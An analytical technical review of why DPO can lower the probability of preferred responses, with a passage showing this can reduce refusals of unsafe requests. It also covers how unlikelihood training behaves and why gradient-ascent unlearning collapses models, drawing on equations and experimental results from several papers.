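The positive and negative updates therefore have the same weight, w. If β is 0.1, w starts at 0.05, falls to 0.027 when the margin reaches 10, and is 0.0007 at a margin of 50. DPO's updates shrink once it has separated a pair, whereas plain negative updates on a fixed dataset do not. Negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, uses a similar factor.

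But w depends only on the margin, not on how likely either response is, so the loss does nothing to stop both from becoming less likely together. If both lose 50 units of log-probability, each becomes about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely, but the margin, the loss and w stay the same.

### The condition for a fall

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights, and η for the step size. *Gradient-Gated DPO* gives the effect of one small step on the preferred response:

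change in log π(y⁺) ≈ η · w · (|g⁺|² − g⁺ · g⁻)

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred response up, and the second is the effect on that same response of pushing the rejected one down. The preferred response becomes less likely when the second term is larger, which requires g⁻ to be longer than g⁺ and to point in a broadly similar direction.

Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their dot product is 1.5, so the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.5ηw. The log-probability of the rejected response falls by 7.5ηw, so the margin still grows.

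In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the dot product of the two directions was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, so pushing down the rejected response usually pushes down on the preferred one too. Many pairs are very similar. In one, the only real difference is that the preferred response calls Dan, who gets a coke out of a cooler, the protagonist.

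Token probabilities affect the lengths of the gradients. A rejected response full of unlikely tokens tends to have a long gradient. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses beforehand makes their tokens more likely, which shortens the preferred response's gradient, g⁺. A longer rejected gradient and a shorter g⁺ both make it easier for the preferred response's probability to fall, but the effect is limited because each token's gradient is bounded.

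### The one-over-p explanation

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, propose an effect with no such limit. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

(derivative for π(y⁻)) / (derivative for π(y⁺)) = −π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)

If the rejected response is a thousand times less likely than the preferred one, the derivative of the loss with respect to its probability is a thousand times larger. When β is below one, as it usually is, this derivative grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, while the preferred response's derivative vanishes. On this analysis, DPO gradually stops teaching the preferred response and only suppresses the rejected one.

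The algebra is correct, but training changes weights rather than probabilities. The derivative with respect to a log-probability equals the derivative with respect to the probability, multiplied by that probability. This multiplication removes the imbalance, so both derivatives have size w. Suppose β is 0.1, the margin is already large, and the rejected response becomes another thousand times less likely while the preferred one's probability doesn't change. The derivative with respect to the rejected probability grows about 500-fold, but w falls by half, so the push on both responses weakens.

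Yan and colleagues support their account with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses were preferred answers, four were rejected ones, and two never appeared in the preference data. The preferred and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. The derivative for the rejected responses rose sharply at the same time, but it contains one over their probability, so it would rise as they became less likely, whatever caused the displacement. The network's inner layers also changed during training, so the experiment can't separate Yan and colleagues' explanation from one based on shared representations.

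In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to the weights, where it fails. They write the rejected response's gradient as ∇π(y⁻)/π(y⁻) and infer that it becomes extremely large as π(y⁻) approaches zero, but the ratio stays bounded because ∇π(y⁻) shrinks in proportion to π(y⁻). *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the logarithm's curvature amplifies the rejected term, but this argument is also about probabilities, not weights.

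The method that Xiao and colleagues propose may still help, for a different reason. Their loss is

−log π(y⁺) + π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)

The gradient of the second term is ∇ log π(y⁻) multiplied by π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻), so the update against the rejected response shrinks as that response becomes less likely, regardless of what happens to the preferred one. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, its update has less than 1% of its original weight, while the preferred response's update still has full weight. Under DPO with β = 0.1, both updates would still have about 76% of their original weight if the preferred response's probability had not changed. In training runs on Mistral-7B, the probability of the preferred responses fell less with this loss than with DPO.

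### Squeezing and the linear model

Squeezing could also lower the preferred response, which may be among the losers when a negative update shifts probability to the top tokens.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, training Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 11.9 and that of the rejected ones by 26.4, while raising that of the model's top tokens by 5.9. Regions of the output distribution that were already unlikely lost the most, as squeezing predicts, but this pattern doesn't show what started the losses.

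In the simplest case, squeezing cannot be the cause. Ren and Sutherland derived it for a model whose hidden state, the list of numbers that the output layer turns into logits, stays fixed during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* proves that in this setting, DPO on a pair of single tokens never lowers the preferred one. Its log-probability changes at the rate

w · (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) · |h|²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens and h is the hidden state. None of these factors can be negative. The positive update cancels the squeezing.

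Squeezing may still contribute with longer responses. Both updates concern the same prediction when each response is a single token, but they need not cancel once longer responses diverge.

### Displacement with a single token

*Unintentional Unalignment* nevertheless reports displacement with single-token answers when the whole network is trained. The experiments used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. After brief fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the model was trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

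| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
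| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token lost at least 0.21 in every run. A model that trained to prefer "No" over "Never" could end up answering "Yes".

Neither of the other explanations works here, because the squeezing cancels out and the push on each of the two logits has size w, however unlikely the rejected token is. The drop in the preferred answer's probability must therefore come from changes in the hidden state.

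A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than it raises either of theirs.

Suppose the preferred answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", and the output vectors are (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, 0) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". Moving the hidden state by the difference between "No" and "Never", (1, 1), lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so the margin improves, but it raises the logit of "Yes" by 4. The step moves the hidden state away from "Never" and therefore away from disagreement in general. Training also adjusts the output vectors, which favours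 "No", so "No" becomes less likely only when the movement of the hidden state outweighs that adjustment.

### Measuring similarity

For longer responses, the same analysis leads to a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let a be the sum of the model's hidden states at every position of the preferred response, and b the same sum for the rejected response. Then

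CHES = a · b − |a|²

This has the same form as the condition for a fall in the preferred response's probability, but with hidden states in place of gradients. A high score means that the sum of the rejected response's hidden states extends far in the direction of the preferred response's sum.

The researchers tested the score on UltraFeedback by ranking the pairs and running DPO separately on five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, displacement was greater in groups with higher scores, and the preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden states predicted displacement.

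The CHES score contains no token probabilities, so its success suggests that similarity matters more than how unlikely the rejected response is. But a longer rejected response tends to raise the score, because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive dot products with one another. A longer response also contributes more tokens to the gradient and has a lower probability as a whole, so the experiment doesn't fully separate similarity from length.

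The theory behind the score also simplifies by assuming that training can adjust every hidden state freely, but in a real network all the hidden states depend on the same weights.

### Training refusals that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo safety training. The researchers tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

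| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training against one refusal also made similar refusals less likely, much as training against "Never" had made "No" less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also reduced refusals.

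Because the models had sampled both responses themselves, the rejected ones were not especially unlikely at the start. This suggests that low initial probability isn't necessary for preferred responses to become less likely. A comparison with outside data supports the same conclusion. When the researchers used human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not fall.

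### Remedies

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Training on fewer pairs could explain a smaller fall, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, which always pushes its probability up, also prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Xiao and colleagues note that adding this loss also protects mathematical ability but does poorly on tests of chat and instruction following.

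Ren and Sutherland instead change the model's starting point by fine-tuning it on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO as usual. This makes the rejected responses more likely, which should weaken squeezing. During DPO, other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens gained less. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers beat the ordinary model's only 47% of the time before DPO, but 69% of the time after four epochs of it. With Claude 3 as the judge, they won 60% of the time after four epochs.

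DPO-Shift changes the balance between the two updates by multiplying the rejected response's part of the margin by a number f slightly below one. If f is 0.95 and both responses lose 50 units of log-probability, the adjusted margin falls by 2.5, so the loss now penalizes an equal drop in both. If f were 1.05, the same drop would raise the adjusted margin by 2.5. When Yang and colleagues tried that value on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

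For a small step, DPO-Shift's gain over ordinary DPO in the preferred response's log-probability is provably proportional to 1 − f and to the average weighted dot product of the two responses' gradients. DPO-Shift therefore helps most when those gradients are aligned. But lowering f also shrinks the margin, so the model becomes worse at telling the two responses apart.

Gradient-Gated DPO weakens the negative update only when the rejected response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected part of the margin by

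g = σ(50 · (s − τ))

where s summarises the rejected response's token probabilities and τ is a threshold. One version uses their geometric mean for s and sets τ to 0.10. As s approaches zero, g falls to 0.7%, which almost switches the negative update off. The other version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and sets τ to 0.005, and its g never falls below 44%. Because the gate slows the growth of the margin, it also keeps w larger for longer, so the model goes on learning from the preferred response.

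The next table compares how much several methods change log-probabilities from those of the fine-tuned model, using Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. IPO replaces the DPO loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each response's change in log-probability.

| Method | Change in margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
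| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Fine-tuning on both responses reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not help the preferred ones. This suggests that squeezing and displacement are partly separate problems. Cal-DPO and the gates both made the preferred responses more likely, and they make the loss depend on more than the ordinary margin.

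The success of the gates is the best evidence that negative updates on already unlikely responses contribute to displacement. But the gates also reduce the total strength of the negative updates, so a uniform reduction of the same average size might work as well without targeting those responses. The DPO-Shift result doesn't settle whether it would unless its average reduction was as large.

The gates raised the preferred responses' probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that they improved the answers is weaker, because although GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 favoured the gated models in all 32 comparisons, by 52% to 69%, the comparisons reused the same 30 prompts. Displacement varied greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

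Another remedy is to use on-policy pairs. Both Ren and Sutherland, and Yan and colleagues, favour them because the rejected responses start out more likely. Earlier studies had also found that on-policy pairs generally work better than off-policy pairs. But a model that already refuses most unsafe requests will often produce two refusals. On-policy sampling can therefore avoid unlikely rejected responses but create pairs that are too similar, as happened in the refusal experiment.

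### When the fall matters

Any single long response has so little probability that lowering it frees almost none for other responses. The drop matters because many similar responses can become less likely at the same time, and the harm depends on which responses become more likely instead.

Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses. For example, when "Yes" loses probability to the same word with a leading space, the answer hasn't changed. In general chat, many replies can be equally good, and DPO often improves models despite displacement.

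In the DPO-Shift experiments, making preferred responses more likely did not reliably improve the quality of the model's answers. With f at 0.95, the typical probability of a token in the preferred test responses was about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after ordinary DPO. But Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench at that setting, slightly below its 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both methods. Other settings produced better scores, but with f at 0.5 both models scored well below their DPO results.

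Displacement is more likely to cause errors in mathematics, where few responses are correct, because probability taken from a correct solution will probably go to a wrong one. Several studies have found that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

Probability can also move to responses that appear nowhere in the preference data, as it did in the ten-response network of Yan and colleagues. *Rethinking DPO* reports the same shift in its experiments. No judge has compared those responses with the preferred ones, so the training data don't show whether they are good. In the refusal experiment, some of them complied with unsafe requests. The preferred response's log-probability falls in both harmless and dangerous cases, so developers have to sample new answers from the trained model to tell the cases apart.

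## Does unlikelihood training avoid the problem?

Unlikelihood training mostly avoids the problem for outputs that are already unlikely, because its push on a token weakens as the token's probability falls. It pushes hardest on tokens the model gives high probability. The gradient stays bounded even there, contrary to warnings in two 2026 papers that it explodes, and the instability they describe probably has other causes.

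### A penalty on repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. Models of that time often repeated the same text when they always chose the most likely next token. One continued a scene about failing engines by repeating "We're going to crash".

For each unwanted token with probability p, the method adds the loss

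−log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches one. In the token-level form, the unwanted tokens at each position are all those that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. The total loss at that position is

−log p(correct token) − α · (sum over unwanted tokens c of log(1 − p(c)))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Training passages ran to 1,536 tokens, so a late position could have hundreds of unwanted tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely. Lowering their log-likelihoods directly would push on each one at almost full strength. Unlikelihood pushes on each roughly in proportion to its probability, so only the likely repeats matter.

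In the sequence-level form, the model continues a 50-token opening for 100 tokens, and the loss penalises every generated token that belongs to a repeated phrase. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the model for only 1,500 updates, using this penalty in about half of them and the model's earlier loss in the rest. The table shows results on Wikipedia articles when the model always chose the most likely next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on real text, so lower is better.

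| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Distinct words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. They preferred the model trained with the token-level penalty alone in only 57%, which could be due to chance.

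### A weight that fades with probability

Since ∇p equals p ∇ log p, the gradient of the unlikelihood loss is

∇[−log(1 − p)] = ∇p / (1 − p) = (p / (1 − p)) · ∇ log p

A training step moves against this gradient, so it is a negative update with the weight function p/(1 − p). At a probability of 0.001, the update is about a thousandth as strong as one that lowers log p directly. The two are equally strong at 0.5, and the unlikelihood update is stronger above that.

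Multiplying the softmax gradient of log p by this weight gives a gradient of p on the unwanted token's logit and −qp/(1 − p) on the logit of each competing token with probability q. The competing tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the squares of those probabilities sum to at most (1 − p)², and the full logit gradient has length at most √2 · p.

| Probability of unwanted token | Derivative of the loss with respect to p | Gradient on its logit, unlikelihood | Gradient on its logit, lowering log p directly |
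|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

The weight also shrinks the squeezing effect. In the earlier five-token example, a direct negative update against E, which had a probability of 0.001, raised the probability of the top token, A, by 0.101. With the same step size, an unlikelihood update raises it by only about 0.0001. The weight shortens the update without changing its direction, so A still gains far more than E loses, but both changes are tiny.

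Unlike log p, the unlikelihood loss also has a floor, so even on a fixed dataset the push dies away as p approaches zero.

### Does the gradient explode near one?

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that unlikelihood training avoids the problem. Its method fine-tunes a model on 50,000 correct solutions that are fairly unlikely under the model, and can also apply unlikelihood training to 50,000 wrong solutions that are likely under it. The paper calculates that, for a wrong token with a probability of 0.99, the factor p/(1 − p) multiplies the gradient on every other logit by 99. The factor is right, but the other tokens share a probability of only 0.01, so the gradients on their logits add up to 0.99.

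In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) also warn of gradient explosions, although their appendix derives a logit gradient proportional to p. The loss and its derivative with respect to p both go to infinity as p approaches one. The softmax cancels the derivative's growth with a factor of 1 − p, just as it cancels 1/p for unlikely outputs.

Rounding can cause a real explosion. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability p within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one rounds to exactly one. Computing log(1 − p) then gives minus infinity, and the gradient calculation may multiply infinity by zero. *Pivot-SD* (2026) guards against numerical problems by keeping p slightly below one when it computes the loss. Computing log(1 − p) from the other tokens' logits avoids the rounding.

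### Other causes of instability

A more likely cause is that unlikelihood training strongly penalizes correct tokens. A wrong solution to a math problem consists mostly of ordinary grammar and valid steps, and the model assigns a high probability to many of these tokens. Unlikelihood training penalizes those tokens the most. If a token has a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood training lowers its logit by 0.9, while ordinary training on the same token in a correct solution raises it by only 0.1.

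Suppose a token appears equally often, in the same context, in right and wrong solutions. The two pushes balance when

p = 1 / (1 + α)

With α at one, training therefore lowers a good token's probability from 0.99 towards 0.5. With α at 0.0001, the value Mu and colleagues chose, the balance lies at 0.9999, so the penalty does the token little harm. This effect is enough to explain why they were right to keep the penalty small, even without an explosion.

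Their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a large penalty, since they report only three values of α, all far below one. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% without the penalty, 35.4% with α at 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. The middle value did worst, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of the difference. Across six benchmarks, the penalty slightly lowered average accuracy after fine-tuning, from 26.2% to 25.6% in the 1.5B model and from 38.8% to 37.0% in a 7B model. After further reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model trained with the penalty scored 0.6 points higher than the one trained without it, and the two 7B models tied.

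Pei and colleagues did observe a collapse, but not with plain unlikelihood. In their method, the model solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would lead a careless student astray on it. A frozen copy of the original model scores each token of the solution with and without that instruction. The loss penalises only tokens that the instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase. It also replaces −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), whose gradient on the token's logit is

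G · p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

where G is the increase in probability. This gradient peaks at G/8, when p is two-thirds, and fades towards zero at both ends.

Another term normally keeps the model close to its starting point. When Pei and colleagues removed it, the model drifted, learned and forgot in cycles, and collapsed after about 120 steps. Exploding logit gradients cannot have caused the collapse, because this loss cannot produce a logit gradient above one-eighth on the penalised token. The missing term is a better explanation. The model can drift even when gradients are small, because the Adam optimiser rescales them when there are no larger ones.

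Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) saw something similar with plain negative losses in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. Their model produced only disfluent text after a few steps without ordinary likelihood training on the acceptable tokens.

The newer methods therefore try to choose better targets. *Pivot-SD*, which trains models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, applies unlikelihood only at selected "pivot" tokens of a failed answer and leaves the answer's valid syntax and algebra alone. The selective penalty of Pei and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen3 models on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points at 1.7B parameters, 7.5 at 4B and 6.0 at 8B. These gains may not have come from suppressing bad reasoning, because the method also worked well when the frozen copy received an irrelevant Wikipedia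 passage instead of the misleading instruction.

### The objection about the correct token

Lin and colleagues argued in 2021 that the combined loss can train the correct token in the wrong direction. If p_neg is the probability of a single unwanted token and p_k that of the correct one, the gradient of the loss on the correct token's logit is

(1 − α · p_neg / (1 − p_neg)) · p_k − 1

The bracket turns negative when p_neg exceeds 1/(α + 1), or 0.5 when α = 1. The gradient's magnitude then exceeds one and grows as p_k rises. Lin and colleagues reason that training would lower p_k because it shrinks gradients.

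But training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient, whatever happens to the gradient's size. The expression above stays negative, so each step raises the correct token's logit, and by more than ordinary training would. For example, if α is 1, an unwanted token has probability 0.8, and the correct token and a third token each have probability 0.1, a step of size 1 raises the correct token's probability to 0.55 with the penalty and to 0.35 without it.

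The combined loss has another, milder drawback. Above the same threshold, it raises the logits of all the other wrong tokens too. In this example, the third token rises to 0.20, whereas an ordinary step would take it to 0.13.

Lin and colleagues did find that unlikelihood training made a model's predictions worse. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with it on Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 16.1, against 13.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Their alternative, ScaleGrad, multiplies the probabilities of all tokens that have not yet appeared by a number below one, renormalises, and applies the ordinary loss. The model must then give new tokens higher probabilities to reach the same loss. ScaleGrad gave a perplexity of 14.2 and cut repeated three-word sequences from 42% to 14%, compared with 29% for unlikelihood training.

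The choice of unwanted tokens may explain the higher perplexity better than the gradient on the correct token does. Welleck and colleagues found that 49% of the words in human text had already appeared in the previous 128 words. Penalizing every earlier word therefore lowers the probability of many words that the model has good reason to expect.

### Comparison with preference training

Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, compare unlikelihood with DPO and a method called ExMATE, which adds the unwanted response's typical token probability to the loss, without a logarithm. For a single token, the penalty is p, which gives a weight function of p and a gradient of p(1 − p) on the logit. This gradient is close to zero for a token at probability 0.001, as it is with unlikelihood, but also for a token at 0.99, where unlikelihood's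 gradient is large.

When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, DPO's positive and negative updates cancel on the logits of all other tokens. Unlikelihood training and ExMATE give the two updates different weights, so they change those other logits too.

Unlikelihood's gradient on the correct token is bounded, although Tuan and Wang also write that it explodes. The gradient is p/(1 − p) times the correct token's probability, which cannot exceed 1 − p, so the product never exceeds p. Consistent with this, Tuan and Wang saw no exploding gradients in their experiments on CausalDialogue, a set of conversations in which the same reply follows a right and a slightly wrong context. They attribute this to the low probabilities involved.

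On that dataset, unlikelihood training separated good examples from bad ones better than ordinary training did, but had higher perplexity. DPO failed to separate them and also had high perplexity. ExMATE improved both measures. On Anthropic's preference data, DPO separated the examples most but had much worse perplexity, while ExMATE again improved both measures slightly.

However, the separation measure is weak evidence, because it subtracts the raw probabilities of whole responses, and on CausalDialogue those differences were below 10⁻²⁶ before training. GPT-4 also judged sampled answers and preferred ExMATE followed by DPO to ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO by 56% to 38%, but that comparison did not include unlikelihood training.

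### Specifying where the probability should go

Zhang and colleagues object that unlikelihood training lowers a token's probability without specifying which tokens should gain it. Their method, Targeted Negative Training, sets a target distribution at every position. Where a token is unwanted, the target is the original model's prediction with that token's probability set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to one. Of all the distributions that exclude the token, this is the closest to the original in reverse KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. At all other positions, the target is the original prediction.

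In the five-token example, removing A would keep B 2.9 times as likely as C. A single unlikelihood step against A raises that ratio to 3.9, because it increases the logits of likely tokens most.

The two methods are nevertheless closely related. In the version of Targeted Negative Training that uses forward KL divergence, which compares the distributions in the opposite order, the first step on an unwanted token is identical to an unlikelihood step. The logit gradient is the current prediction minus the target, which is p for the unwanted token and −qp/(1 − p) for each of the others. After the first step, unlikelihood's implicit target changes with the model because it is the *current* prediction with the token removed, while the target in Targeted Negative Training remains the original model's prediction with the token removed.

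Zhang and colleagues tested this on T5, a model with 220 million parameters that they had trained to reply to online comments. The table compares versions that cut toxic replies by at least 75%. BLEU measures how closely the new replies match the original model's, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Loss on unwanted tokens | Loss on other tokens | BLEU | Toxic replies | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 100 | 8.2% | 4 |
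| Unlikelihood | Likelihood | 37.1 | 1.7% | 1,122 |
| Targeted | Likelihood | 39.2 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Targeted | Match the original | 60.2 | 1.0% | 3 |

Changing only the loss on unwanted tokens removed nearly all the stray question marks but hardly changed the similarity. Most of the gain in similarity came from matching the original model on the other tokens. Ordinary likelihood training on a model's own output keeps pushing the probability of the model's top choices towards one, which changes the model even where nothing was wrong.

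The results were more mixed when the researchers tried to remove invented facts from news summaries. Only one targeted version cut them by 75%. Its summaries had fewer stray characters and repeats than those from unlikelihood training, but matched the originals slightly less well. With a one-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model, the targeted methods gave a better trade-off up to a 50% reduction, but larger reductions were hard to achieve. These methods also require labels for individual tokens and a copy of the original model in memory during training.

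### Little power over rare outputs

The weight that limits the effect of unlikely tokens on a model also makes those tokens hard to suppress. With simplified steps of size one on the logits, halving the probability of a token at 0.001 takes roughly 500 to 1,000 unlikelihood steps, depending on how the other tokens share the remaining probability, while a single direct negative step more than halves it. For a token at one in a million, halving takes at least half a million unlikelihood steps.

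Sampling the unwanted outputs from the model makes the signal even weaker. The model produces a token with probability p, and the loss then pushes its logit down with strength p, so the average push per position is p², or one in a million for a token at 0.001. The targeted losses also start with small gradients. Forward KL's initial gradient is the same as unlikelihood's, and the reverse KL that Zhang and colleagues used has an initial gradient only about seven times larger for a token at 0.001.

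Raising α does not solve this. An α of 1,000 would restore a push of about 1 on an unwanted token with probability 0.001, but it would also create a push of 500 on any unwanted token with probability 0.5. Adam does not solve it either, because it preserves the relative sizes of the gradients within a batch, and the positive updates that keep the model fluent are far larger. Unlikelihood training is therefore much better suited to frequent faults, such as repetition, than to a harmful answer the model would give once in a million attempts.

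## Why does unlearning by gradient ascent destroy a model?

Gradient ascent destroys a model because it keeps lowering the probability of text that the model has already unlearned. Its push against a token is strongest when the token is already unlikely, and it never stops, whereas the push from unlikelihood training weakens as the token becomes unlikely. One paper attributes the collapse to a factor of 1/p, which explodes as the token's probability p approaches zero, but models also collapsed in experiments where the updates could not explode. Newer methods let the push fade or limit how it can change the weights. They preserve much more of the model, but it is less clear that they remove the targeted knowledge.

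### Two hundred invented authors

Developers turn to unlearning when someone asks them to delete personal data, or when a model has memorised copyrighted or hazardous text. The ideal result is the model they would have had without the forget set, but training it from scratch usually costs too much. Gradient ascent approximates it by running ordinary training in reverse. It minimises

average, over the forget set, of log π(y | x)

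where y is the answer to prompt x. Every step is a negative update with a weight function of one.

The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is small enough for researchers to train the ideal model, one that never saw the data to be forgotten, and compare the unlearned model with it. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

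TOFU has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model trained only on the retain set. A low value is evidence that the outputs differ, and researchers count anything above 0.05 as success. Model utility combines performance on the retained authors, real people and general facts.

### Collapse after six steps

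Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. At 5% or 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05. Model utility soon dropped to zero and the answers turned into gibberish, a failure the researchers called catastrophic collapse. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent it.

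Forget quality fell, even though gibberish reveals nothing about the authors, because a model that was never trained on them answers in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, and gibberish looks nothing like that. Stopping when forget quality peaks would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when the peak would come.

### Steps that never shrink

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with a linear classifier. Once the probability of a forgotten answer is close to zero, the gradient for that answer's weights stays roughly equal to the input vector. Each further step therefore changes the weights by about the same amount, even though the model has already forgotten the answer.

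In logistic regression with nearly perpendicular inputs, gradient ascent provably moves the model away from its starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps. The theorem measures this distance by the change in the logits on the forget set, so it shows that gradient ascent overshoots its target, but it doesn't show that other predictions get worse.

A small simulation trained only the output weights of a two-layer network, with the inner layer fixed at random values, using 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Gradient ascent soon brought predictions on the forget set close to those of a retrained model. Predictions on the retain set then kept drifting away from the retrained model's, even when the loss included the retain set. With a fixed inner layer, the gradient for each example cannot exceed the length of its feature vector, so the collapse happened without exploding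 gradients.

### What passed 10¹⁷?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, give a different explanation. They write the gradient for each token as

(1/p) · ∇p

and name the first factor "inverse confidence". As gradient ascent lowers p, this factor grows, and they hold it mainly responsible for the damage. When they made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the TOFU authors, inverse confidence passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30 of about 60.

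The paper doesn't make clear what this number measures. The main text defines inverse confidence for single tokens, but the appendix that reports the figure uses one over the probability of a whole sequence. A single token with an inverse confidence of 10¹⁷ is practically impossible, but a 40-token answer reaches that value when its tokens have a typical probability of 0.38.

The size of the update doesn't explain the damage on either reading. Softmax makes ∇p shrink in proportion to p, so the gradient of log p with respect to the target's logit is 1 − p. This is almost exactly 1 for the single token and about 0.62 for each token of the 40-token answer.

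Wang and colleagues' measurements confirm that the update was far smaller. The dot product they report between the gradient-ascent gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set reached about −3.5 × 10⁵. The two gradients are exact opposites, so this number is minus the squared length of the gradient, which makes the length about 590.

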